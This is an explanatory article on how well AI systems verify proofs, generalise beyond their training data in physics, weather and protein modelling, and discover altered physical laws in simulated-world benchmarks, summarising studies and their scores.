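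Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs counts against a constant or falling risk for five leading models in an earlier data set. The analysis relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in a newer data set the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites a finding that a model's attempts at a given task all succeed or all fail in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent. If a model always fails at a task, taking a vote across ten attempts won't help.

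### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has a much better checker. Davis (2018) explains in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics* that almost every rigorous proof can be written as a list of strings of symbols, in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, if "A" and "if A then B" are both on the list, "B" can be added. A simple program can check that a proof follows these rules without using the meaning of A or B, and the same program works in nearly every branch of mathematics.

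Proof assistants such as Lean make this practical. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. This stops errors from building up. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and each attempt a model makes at a step has a 50% chance of being valid. Without a checker, the chance of a valid proof is about 1 in 10^301. With one, the model can retry each step until Lean accepts it, which takes about 2,000 attempts in total. The model still has to find steps that lead toward the theorem, since not every valid step does.

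Writing a proof in this form used to be laborious. A team of fifteen took six years to verify the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result in algebra. Language models have begun to do some of the work. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) report that the computer scientist Josef Urban used one to formalise theorems in topology. They also report that the mathematician Terence Tao put an argument from one of his own papers into Lean and found a subtle gap, a step that had seemed obvious but had no rigorous justification.

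AI systems are also producing new mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Burtsev and colleagues call this perhaps the first major mathematical result by a machine. By June, a system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, had helped solve several other Erdős problems, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved some of the research-level challenges in a collection called First Proof.

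Companies announced much of this themselves, and one of the article's five authors works at Google DeepMind. But mathematical claims are unusually easy for outsiders to test, because anyone with the training can read the proof. Until experts or a proof assistant have checked a long proof written in ordinary language, a single bad step could still ruin the result.

Other AI methods rely on a different kind of automatic check. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions as computer programs, scores them and develops the best ones further. On 67 problems, it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Conjectures are harder for a program to score. Most of the ones AI systems propose are trivial, already known or false, and mathematicians have to pick out the good ones.

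### What a proof does not certify

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions, but not that the theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but forgets to write "primes". Lean will accept a one-line proof that every such number is the sum of two numbers. A person still has to read the statement to catch the missing word.

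Formalising a statement is harder when it is about the physical world. Davis tried to formalise a well-known puzzle in which two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 75 and 25 miles an hour while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150. The trains meet after an hour, so the bird flies 150 miles. Davis has thirty years' practice with logical notation, but he needed several hours to express the puzzle correctly. The phrase "flies back and forth" alone took two complicated axioms.

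Even a perfect formalisation would show only that the bird flies 150 miles if the trains and the bird keep to the stated speeds. A proof assistant can certify that the argument is valid but not that it is sound, because someone has to measure the speeds. Davis asks whether software could one day check arguments that connect physical theories with observations. Such software would have to handle claims about how an instrument works and how far to trust a reading.

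Measurements can also be wrong, and an agent may ignore a result that contradicts its premises. But without measurements, it has no way to discover that a law it relies on is false. A proof assistant could have certified every line of the nineteenth-century calculation of Mercury's orbit from Newton's laws, but the answer was slightly wrong, which astronomers learned by observing the planet.

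## Do learned heuristics hold outside the conditions they were trained on?

Johannes Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions accurately without knowing what force moved them. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also covers problems that Kepler's rules don't, such as how hard the sun pulls on each planet. A trained network that predicts well could resemble either Kepler's rules or Newton's law. Testing the network in familiar conditions won't show which it resembles, because both give the right answer there.

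### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this called an inductive-bias probe. The researchers take a trained network and briefly train it on a few examples of a small new task, whose answers depend only on the true state of the system. They then look at how the network answers the remaining cases. The examples are consistent with many possible answers to those cases, so the network's guesses show which cases it treats as alike.

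In the simplest version, an agent starts on the first square of a row and moves left or right. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square, so a network that tracks the agent's position should give the same answer for both in any new task about squares. The networks did this well for very short rows and worse for longer ones, although all of them predicted legal moves perfectly.

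In the main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a list of positions over time. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true values. Because they had scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, the masses no longer mattered. The transformer only had to predict a force directed toward the sun that followed the inverse-square rule, but its predictions were poor.

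The researchers repeated the exercise on 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Symbolic regression produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers tested a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based its predictions on the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

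That comparison favors the simple method, because it received the masses directly. A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its path, since light and heavy bodies fall alike. But the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test system, which was enough in principle to work out the effect of the masses. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better. The odd formulas show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they may not describe anything the network computes, because symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of bad predictions.

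Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board were frequently the same as on the real one. Its original training rewarded only next-move prediction, so it had kept as much information about the board as that required. Similarly, a network can predict an orbit from its shape without representing a force.

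The networks had still learned something useful. A transformer trained on Othello moves learned to judge which player had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe can test only for a world model that a researcher has specified in advance, so it can't reveal which one a network uses instead.

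A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of those times, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor, even though their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

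### Partial rules and general algorithms

Arithmetic is easier to study than gravity because researchers can look for the calculation inside the network. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or one with certain digits, and make matching answers more likely. For 47 + 38, one rule might boost answers between 80 and 90 and another might boost answers that end in 5. Together they pick out 85, although neither rule can add. This works only when the rules overlap enough to leave one answer, which they may not do for larger numbers.

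Networks can also learn a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. The networks learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. At first, a network memorises the sums it trains on and fails on the others. Much later, it starts to get new sums right too, which is called grokking.

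The method that Nanda and colleagues found inside the network works as follows:

1. The network turns each number into a rotation. The number 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn, and 50 becomes 50/113.
2. It combines the two rotations. The total is 150/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 37/113, so it points to 37. The network gets this from the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
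3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1.

If the whole clock is one full turn, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and its neighbour, 38, scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish them safely. The network therefore uses several speeds of rotation at once. If each hour is 50/113 of a turn instead of 1/113, 37 still scores 1, but 38 scores about −0.94. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds. They confirmed the explanation by disabling parts of the calculation and observing the effect.

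Grokking is gradual, although it looks sudden from outside. The rotation method grows while the memorised answers still interfere with it, and training later removes those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that scores on new sums jump at about the point where the rotation method can compete with the memorised answers.

Several things seem to affect which kind of solution a network learns. One is whether a partial rule is enough to satisfy the training. Knowing the shape of an orbit is enough to predict the next position, but on the 113-hour clock, a nearly right answer counts as wrong. Another is how efficiently the network can represent the general method. A table of all the possible sums on that clock needs 12,769 entries, while a few rotations cover them all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites a proof that the rotation method maximises the margin, which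 is roughly the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong answer for weights of a given size. It also cites work that links this property to grokking.

The same paper also reports that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking becomes weaker as the number of inputs to add rises from two to five. No one can yet reliably predict from a task what a large network will learn.

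Even a general method works only under the rules the network was trained on. A network trained to add on a 113-hour clock would still answer 110 for 60 plus 50 on a 97-hour clock, where the correct answer is 13.

### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting lets us directly compare equations with learned prediction, because both kinds of system forecast the same atmosphere every day. Physics-based models divide the air into cells and calculate how it moves, using approximations where the known physics would take too much computation. AI models learn from about forty years of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. On average, they now often forecast better than the physics-based models, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

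*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on weather outside the range of their training data. The study divided the land into cells a quarter of a degree wide and found the highest and lowest values in each cell for each calendar month over the period 1979 to 2017. In 2020, temperatures rose above the record highs 162,751 times and fell below the record lows 32,991 times, and wind speeds broke records 53,345 times. The study compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

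Over the whole year, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all of them at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES has no such cap, because its equations apply to air at any temperature.

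Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of the gap comes from how the study compared the models. AI models that give a single forecast often learn by minimising squared error, which pushes forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has an equal chance of 32 and 40 degrees. A forecast of 36 has a squared error of 16 either way, while a forecast of 40 has an error of 0 or 64, which averages 32. Even a perfect network trained this way would therefore forecast 36 and miss any record above that. HRES calculates one possible future, so it will sometimes forecast 40. Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken also favours models that predict high values. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by choosing days when the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still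 did better, but they were still comparing forecasts of an average with forecasts of one possible outcome.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022 against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a statistical correction learned from its past errors. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

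| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with learned correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The result depends partly on which data are taken as the actual weather. Both studies relied on reconstructions that combine measurements with a physics-based model, and two of these reconstructions often disagreed about where records were broken in 2022. One contained 622,799 record cases and the other 795,818, but they shared only 317,268. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the reconstruction used to fine-tune them, but results against the other were mixed. The AI ensembles also did better when scored against measurements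 from 5,778 weather stations, though by smaller margins. Their Brier scores for records three days ahead were 7 and 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's.

The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it doesn't rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. It shows that any such weakness didn't make their forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. A local record is also only mildly novel for a network trained on global data, because a July temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Madrid.

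### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a more serious kind of novelty in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, after removing every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere in the world, which took out a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a random quarter instead but kept all the strong storms. They then used both versions to forecast 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest category.

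The control version forecast these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast their paths about as well and was just as good at ordinary weather, but it could not forecast their strength. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The weakest cyclones the researchers had removed had a central pressure of about 988 hectopascals, and Category 5 storms fall below 970. The pressure the model forecast fell much more slowly near 988 and barely went below 980. When the model started from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training, it forecast that the storm would weaken, and its output gave no sign that this forecast was unreliable.

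The model trained without strong tropical cyclones had still seen plenty of low pressures outside the tropics, where storms draw their energy from contrasts in air temperature. That experience did not carry over to tropical cyclones, which draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water. But when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the model forecast much stronger storms in that region than the version that had seen none anywhere. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as a model trained on everything. The model could apply a mechanism it had learned in one place to another, but it could not infer how strong storms behave from weak ones.

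In a cyclone, away from the ground, the pressure difference that pushes air toward the centre should balance the forces that push it outward as it circles. Even in forecasts from the version trained on all the data, this balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A model can therefore forecast a severe storm fairly well while violating this basic physical law, as long as it was trained on similar storms.

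Sun and colleagues tested only one model because retraining is expensive. They expect other models to fail in the same way but haven't shown it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined newer AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, but without removing strong storms from the models' training data. In 2025 the best of these ensembles, FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be compared. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately but underestimated how strong they were. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10 per cent of the reference values.

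The difference between position and strength makes sense, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone aren't rare. But the advantage can disappear when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did not accurately predict rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

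### Drug molecules in altered proteins

AlphaFold 3 and similar co-folding models predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in 80.5 per cent of cases on a standard benchmark, or 93.2 per cent when the researchers specified which pocket of the protein to use. The paper also notes concerns that the test cases may resemble the training data too closely.

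*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tests the models on cases where remembered examples are misleading. The researchers altered the part of the protein that holds the molecule, or chemical groups on the molecule itself, so that the original fit no longer made physical sense. For example, if a negatively charged group sits beside a positively charged part of the protein, making that part negative should push the group away. The models tended to keep the molecule in its original position, even where charges clearly repelled each other or atoms had too little room. In some cases they moved it part of the way out, so they were somewhat sensitive to the changes.

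A co-folding model has to assign every atom a position, so it can't simply output that the molecule no longer binds. Some wrong positions are therefore weaker evidence against the models, but this constraint doesn't explain why they tend to place the molecule in its original position. A chemist using such a model to check whether a mutation will stop a drug from working could get a high-confidence prediction that the drug still binds.

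### Why people combine the two

Equations handle conditions that no one has recorded, while learned models are fast and can correct for details that the equations leave out. Sun and colleagues put the speed advantage of AI weather models at 10,000 to 100,000 times. The simplest way to combine the two approaches is the corrected ensemble in the table, where a formula fitted to a physics-based model's past forecasts adjusts the average and spread of its new ones. This correction alone cut the share of records that fell above every forecast from around 40 per cent to between 9 and 16 per cent, but it also made the ensemble predict records too often.

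AI weather models are hybrids in a looser sense too. They train on past weather reconstructed with the help of a physics-based model, and most start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that such a model also helped produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest also training AI models on extreme events simulated by physics-based models. The training data would then include kinds of storms no one has observed, and the western Pacific results suggest that networks need such examples. They also propose replacing only parts of a physics-based model with networks, or training networks to obey known equations.

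Researchers can also alternate between the two kinds of model. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs a fast AI model with a physics-based climate model to produce rare extremes. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that members of Sun's team are developing a similar feedback loop for forecasting.

Hybrids can help find laws as well as make predictions. Vafa and colleagues contrast their transformer with a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on orbits in 2023, which did recover Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, including the rule that force equals mass times acceleration, so it had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance. This approach depends on the built-in laws being correct. If force were proportional to velocity rather than acceleration, the same network would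 look for a law of gravitation that fitted the wrong forces.

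## Can AI systems discover physical laws that differ from our own?

Lemos and colleagues' network recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but a language model could give the same law from memory. Tests in worlds with altered physical laws avoid this problem because the textbook answer is wrong there, so the agent has to find the right one by experiment.

These tests differ in how much the researchers tell the agent. In the easiest, the agent receives two formulas and has to work out which one holds. In the hardest, it is in a room of balls and boxes and gets no hint that anything is unusual. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, almost always passes the easiest test and usually fails the hardest.

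### Altered versions of known laws

NewtonBench, a set of tests from 2025, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, all based on changed versions of textbook laws. PhysGym, from the same year, has 97 problems and varies how much background the model receives, which helps researchers separate what the model discovers from what it already knew. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 30 per cent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that even slight noise in the measurements halved their performance. In both sets of tests, the model knows from the start which quantities matter.

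*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each real law with an altered one. Twenty of the laws are classics, such as Ohm's law and the law of the pendulum. Another 24 come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. In our world, a one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds to swing back and forth, whether the bob weighs 200 grams or 800. In the altered world, the period also grows with the fourth root of the mass. Leaving aside the other changes listed for this law, if the 200-gram bob still took 2.01 seconds, the 800-gram bob would take 2.01 × 4^0.25, or 2.84 seconds.

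In the easier version of the test, the agent receives both formulas, combined as (1 − s) × original + s × altered, and has to find out whether s is 0 or 1. When Astra answered without observations, it predicted correctly in 98.3 per cent of runs with the original formulas and in none with the altered ones, so it evidently assumed familiar physics. When it could run experiments, it got both kinds right every time, usually after a single measurement, so it readily gave up familiar physics when the alternative was already written down.

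In the harder version, the agent must devise the formula on its own. Before each experiment, it must state at least two hypotheses, give its confidence in each, and predict the result under each. It may submit an answer only when its confidence in one hypothesis passes a set threshold. Zhao and colleagues then test the submitted formula on new inputs. The table shows how often all of Astra's predictions fell within the permitted error, and how often its formula matched the true one exactly.

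| Laws | Predictions right, no observations | Predictions right, four preset observations | Predictions right, own experiments | Exact formula, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, original | 56.7% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Classic, altered | 0% | 20.0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, original | 23.6% | 90.3% | 100% | 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | 0% | 41.7% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

Familiarity clearly helps with the original laws. Astra needed no data for more than half of them, and four observations were enough for the rest. Four observations were rarely enough for the altered versions, but Astra did almost as well on them as on the originals when it ran its own experiments.

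Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws also hinder models by keeping them from accepting altered ones. The results after four observations fit this conclusion, since Astra did worse on altered classic laws, whose originals it knew well, than on altered recent laws. But the researchers altered the two sets in different ways, so the altered classics may be harder.

The exact-formula rates look much worse than the predictions, partly because the standard is so strict. Even when Astra received both formulas and ran its own experiments, it met this standard in only 80 to 85 per cent of runs with classic laws and 44 to 49 per cent with recent ones. Altering the laws cut the rate from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent for the classics but barely changed it for the recent ones. This is probably because Astra can write down a textbook formula exactly once it recognises it, while an altered law has no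 textbook version to recall.

A second measure, the prediction score, shows how far off the predictions were. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 when the errors average the permitted amount. With four preset observations, Astra scored 0.999 on the original classic laws and 0.444 on the altered ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, ran its own experiments on the recent laws and scored 0.925 on the originals and 0.792 on the altered versions. Its exact-formula rates were 20.8 and 13.9 per cent. Sol did worse on the altered laws by both measures, but its predictions for them were much closer than one would expect from its exact-formula rate.

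Still, the exact form of a law matters outside the range of the experiments. Zhao and colleagues observe that the strongest models tend to fit polynomials to the data instead of looking for a physical idea. Suppose an agent fits a quadratic curve to the period of an ordinary pendulum at lengths of 0.2, 1 and 2 metres. The curve is never more than 5 per cent off between those lengths, but it predicts a negative period for a pendulum 10 metres long.

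Choosing good experiments is a separate skill that weaker models lack. On the altered recent laws, GPT-5.6 Terra's predictions were right in 30.6 per cent of runs with four preset observations but in only 5.6 per cent when it chose its own experiments. Sol's rate rose from 36.1 to 73.6 per cent when it chose its own. The strongest models typically needed between 9 and 64 experiments for a successful run on these laws, and Astra sometimes used more than 256.

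When limited to eight observations, agents succeeded more often with preset observations than with ones they chose themselves (65.3 versus 30.6 per cent for Astra). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents that chose their own, because a run still going after eight experiments counted as unsolved. The simulators also add no random noise to measurements, so an agent never has to decide whether a small discrepancy is real.

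### Worlds with a hidden force law

In DiscoverPhysics, the agent has to work out which features of its world matter as well as how they are related. Its instructions say it is a physicist in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours. In each of the 22 worlds, a few particles move in two dimensions under a hidden law. In some worlds the force fades unusually fast with distance, while in others it varies over time or comes partly from particles the agent can't see.

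The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In a typical round, it chooses where to release test particles, how fast they move, how strongly they interact and when to measure them. The simulator returns the measurements with about 5 per cent noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. At the end, it submits an explanation in words and a short program that predicts how particles will move.

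Wiemann and colleagues score both the agent's predictions and its explanation. The prediction error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by how much the positions vary. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a human-written grading guide, and the researchers convert that score to a scale from 0 to 1. To pass a world, an agent needs a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9. The researchers tested eleven models, each five times in every world.

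| Model | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 passed a world in about one of every hundred attempts, and its successor, GPT-5.5, did so in more than one in five. Both leading models in the table now have stronger successors, so the scores show what was possible in the spring of 2026.

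GPT-5.5 predicted better than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Their average explanation scores are too close to rank them, since each has a margin of error of 0.03. They differed more in how they used their experiments. With only two, four or eight rounds, GPT-5.5 gave better explanations, but it hardly improved after the fourth round. Opus kept improving up to the sixteenth and overtook it. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts its constants without reconsidering the idea behind it.

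Both models did better when they chose the starting positions of their test particles than when a program picked them at random, and the difference was larger for Opus. The open-source models did about equally well either way.

### One world, solved and missed

In the world called oscillator, a fixed particle alternately attracts and repels a test particle. The test particle's acceleration toward the fixed particle is 0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r, where p₁ is the fixed particle's source strength, p₂ is the test particle's inertia, r is the distance between them and t is the time. The cosine starts at 1, reaches 0 at time 1 and −1 at time 2, and returns to 1 at time 4.

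Suppose the agent sets p₁ and p₂ to 1 and releases the test particle at rest, at a distance of 4. If the particle kept its initial acceleration of 0.2, it would be 1.6 units closer by time 4. Instead it moves about 0.16 units closer by time 2, then turns back and is near its starting point at time 4. Anyone who follows the particle until then will see that something besides distance affects the force.

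Over a short time, the two laws look almost the same. At time 0.1, the force is only 1.2 per cent weaker than at the start. An agent that observes only this short period will infer a steady attraction that falls off as 1/r, and its data will support that law very well.

In a successful run, Opus 4.7 saw in the first round that the velocities oscillated, so it measured over much longer times in the second. It then concluded that the force depended on time, had the program fit the constants, and submitted the right law after four rounds. In a failed run, it guessed a steady 1/r force from the early motion and measured over shorter and shorter times. Its one request to fit the law to the data ended in an error. It submitted the steady law after five rounds, although it had eleven left.

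The two runs used the same model, instructions and world, and differed only in the random sampling of the model's output. That helps explain why Opus passes so many more worlds in five attempts than in one. But an agent in a real unfamiliar environment would need a way to tell which of its five answers was right. Here, a test over a longer time would have shown that the steady law was wrong.

### Scores that misjudge a discovery

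Some failures had little to do with discovering laws. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 classify 50 runs in which the two leading models missed the prediction threshold in the eleven public worlds. Opus 4.7 judged that in 16 of these runs the agent had the right idea but its program didn't carry it out. In one world with an inverse-square force, for instance, GPT-5.5 found the right law in four of its five runs but still failed, because one test particle heads straight for the centre. The force there grows without limit and small numerical errors become enormous, which led one program to throw the particle 252 units away.

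The judge can also be wrong about an explanation. In the world called fractional, the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a mathematical operator that changes how quickly a force weakens with distance. Qwen3.5 answered that the force falls with the square of the distance and has a strength of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an average squared error of 0.0005. But the judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10, reasoning that an ordinary Laplacian would produce an inverse-square force.

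In two dimensions, an ordinary Laplacian produces a force proportional to 1/r, as the same judge recognised in another world. A fractional Laplacian of order one half produces a force of 1/(2πr²), or about 0.159/r², and Wiemann and colleagues treat 0.159 as the correct constant for this world. Qwen seems to have found the right law and lost half its points for not naming the operator. This is a single example, but it suggests that some of the gap between prediction and explanation comes from the grading.

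The judge, like Opus, is a Claude model, so it may favor Opus. It rated GPT-5.5 above Opus when there were few rounds, which is evidence against a large preference for Claude models but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The models' scores also have no human baseline, so it's unclear how passing half of these worlds compares with what a trained physicist would achieve.

### Notes from earlier experiments

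The contrast between the two oscillator runs suggests that agents might do better if they could learn from their mistakes. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this without retraining. One language model runs experiments, and another reads the records and writes short notes on which strategies worked, when to use them, and which mistakes recur. The system then adds the most useful notes to the instructions for later runs.

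The notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's average explanation score from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another world, called circle. But the later runs took place in the same two worlds, so the notes may have contained the law itself as well as advice on how to look for it. Showing the model only records of earlier runs raised its score to 0.82 in the oscillator world, nearly as high as with the notes, but didn't help in circle.

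Chandra and colleagues also built puzzles that follow ordinary physics, so they are a good test of how far an agent can get by knowing the laws. In one, the agent has to drop a ball onto a catapult to throw another ball onto a target. Small errors grow with every collision, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solved this puzzle or a second hard one without experiments.

One run with notes shows how the agent got around this. The target was at position 3.50. Dropping one ball from a height of −0.5 sent the other ball to 4.78, which was too far. The agent raised the drop to 0, and the other ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. The agent wrote in its notes that such a jump is a sign of chaotic motion, and that it is better to try the midpoint than to continue in small steps. With a drop from −0.25, the other ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough.

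The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.6 the same notes but varied how much it could learn from experiments on the two puzzles. With no experiments, its success rate was 19 per cent, or 45 per cent with longer reasoning. When it could make attempts and learn only whether each had succeeded, the rate was 90 per cent. Full access to the simulator raised this only to 91 per cent. Longer reasoning helped, but much less than learning which attempts had succeeded. With the notes, Astra's success rates on the two puzzles also rose, from 6 and 0 per cent to 100 and 76 per cent.

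### A room with no assignment

In all these tests, the agent knows that it has a problem to solve. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent isn't told of one. The system, LongChang, gives a language model control of a simulated glass room that contains balls and boxes. The model can push, throw, hold and release them, and build devices such as pendulums and scales. Its instructions are to explore freely and report what it learns, with no mention of laws or suggestion that anything is unusual.

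One of the 15 versions of the room obeys ordinary physics, and the other 14 each have one altered law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. A ball with four times the mass of another accelerates half as fast, so it takes about 41 per cent longer to reach the floor. In others, red balls attract each other, nothing can exceed a certain speed, or colliding balls swap colours.

A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks each report. A report counts as a discovery if it identifies the altered law, including what the law applies to and when, and if the recorded experiments support everything the report claims. Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other eleven models never did.

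The percentages are based on 42 runs, three in each of the 14 altered rooms, so Astra made seven discoveries. It identified the correct law in eight runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in seven, but Astra's reports nearly always passed the evidence check, while none from Opus did. A report fails the check if it contains one unsupported claim, but it can pass by making only safe observations. GPT-5.6 Luna passed this way in 38 per cent of its runs without identifying any altered law. The models that scored zero therefore differed, and some came close to a discovery.

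The choice of judge may also have affected the results. OpenAI made the judge as well as Astra and Luna, the two models whose reports passed the evidence check most often. Astra's reports may well be better supported, but no person graded any of them as an independent check.

Yang and colleagues then told Astra that the room might follow unusual rules, asked it to find them, and gave it a clue about each one. It made 12 discoveries in 42 runs instead of seven, and used about 31 turns on average instead of 39. The five extra discoveries could partly be luck. Because the clue was different for each room, the result also doesn't show how much it would help just to know that the laws may have changed. Even with this help, Astra failed in more than 70 per cent of its runs.

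Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help Astra. It still stopped after about 40 turns, with questions unanswered, and made six discoveries. Tools seem to have mattered more, because Astra made only two discoveries when it could not build devices.

### Failing to notice

An agent with no assigned problem must first notice that something needs explaining. In one of the altered rooms, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but any push or throw in the room switches the force off for ten seconds. Astra was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball started to move by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also stop the red one. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

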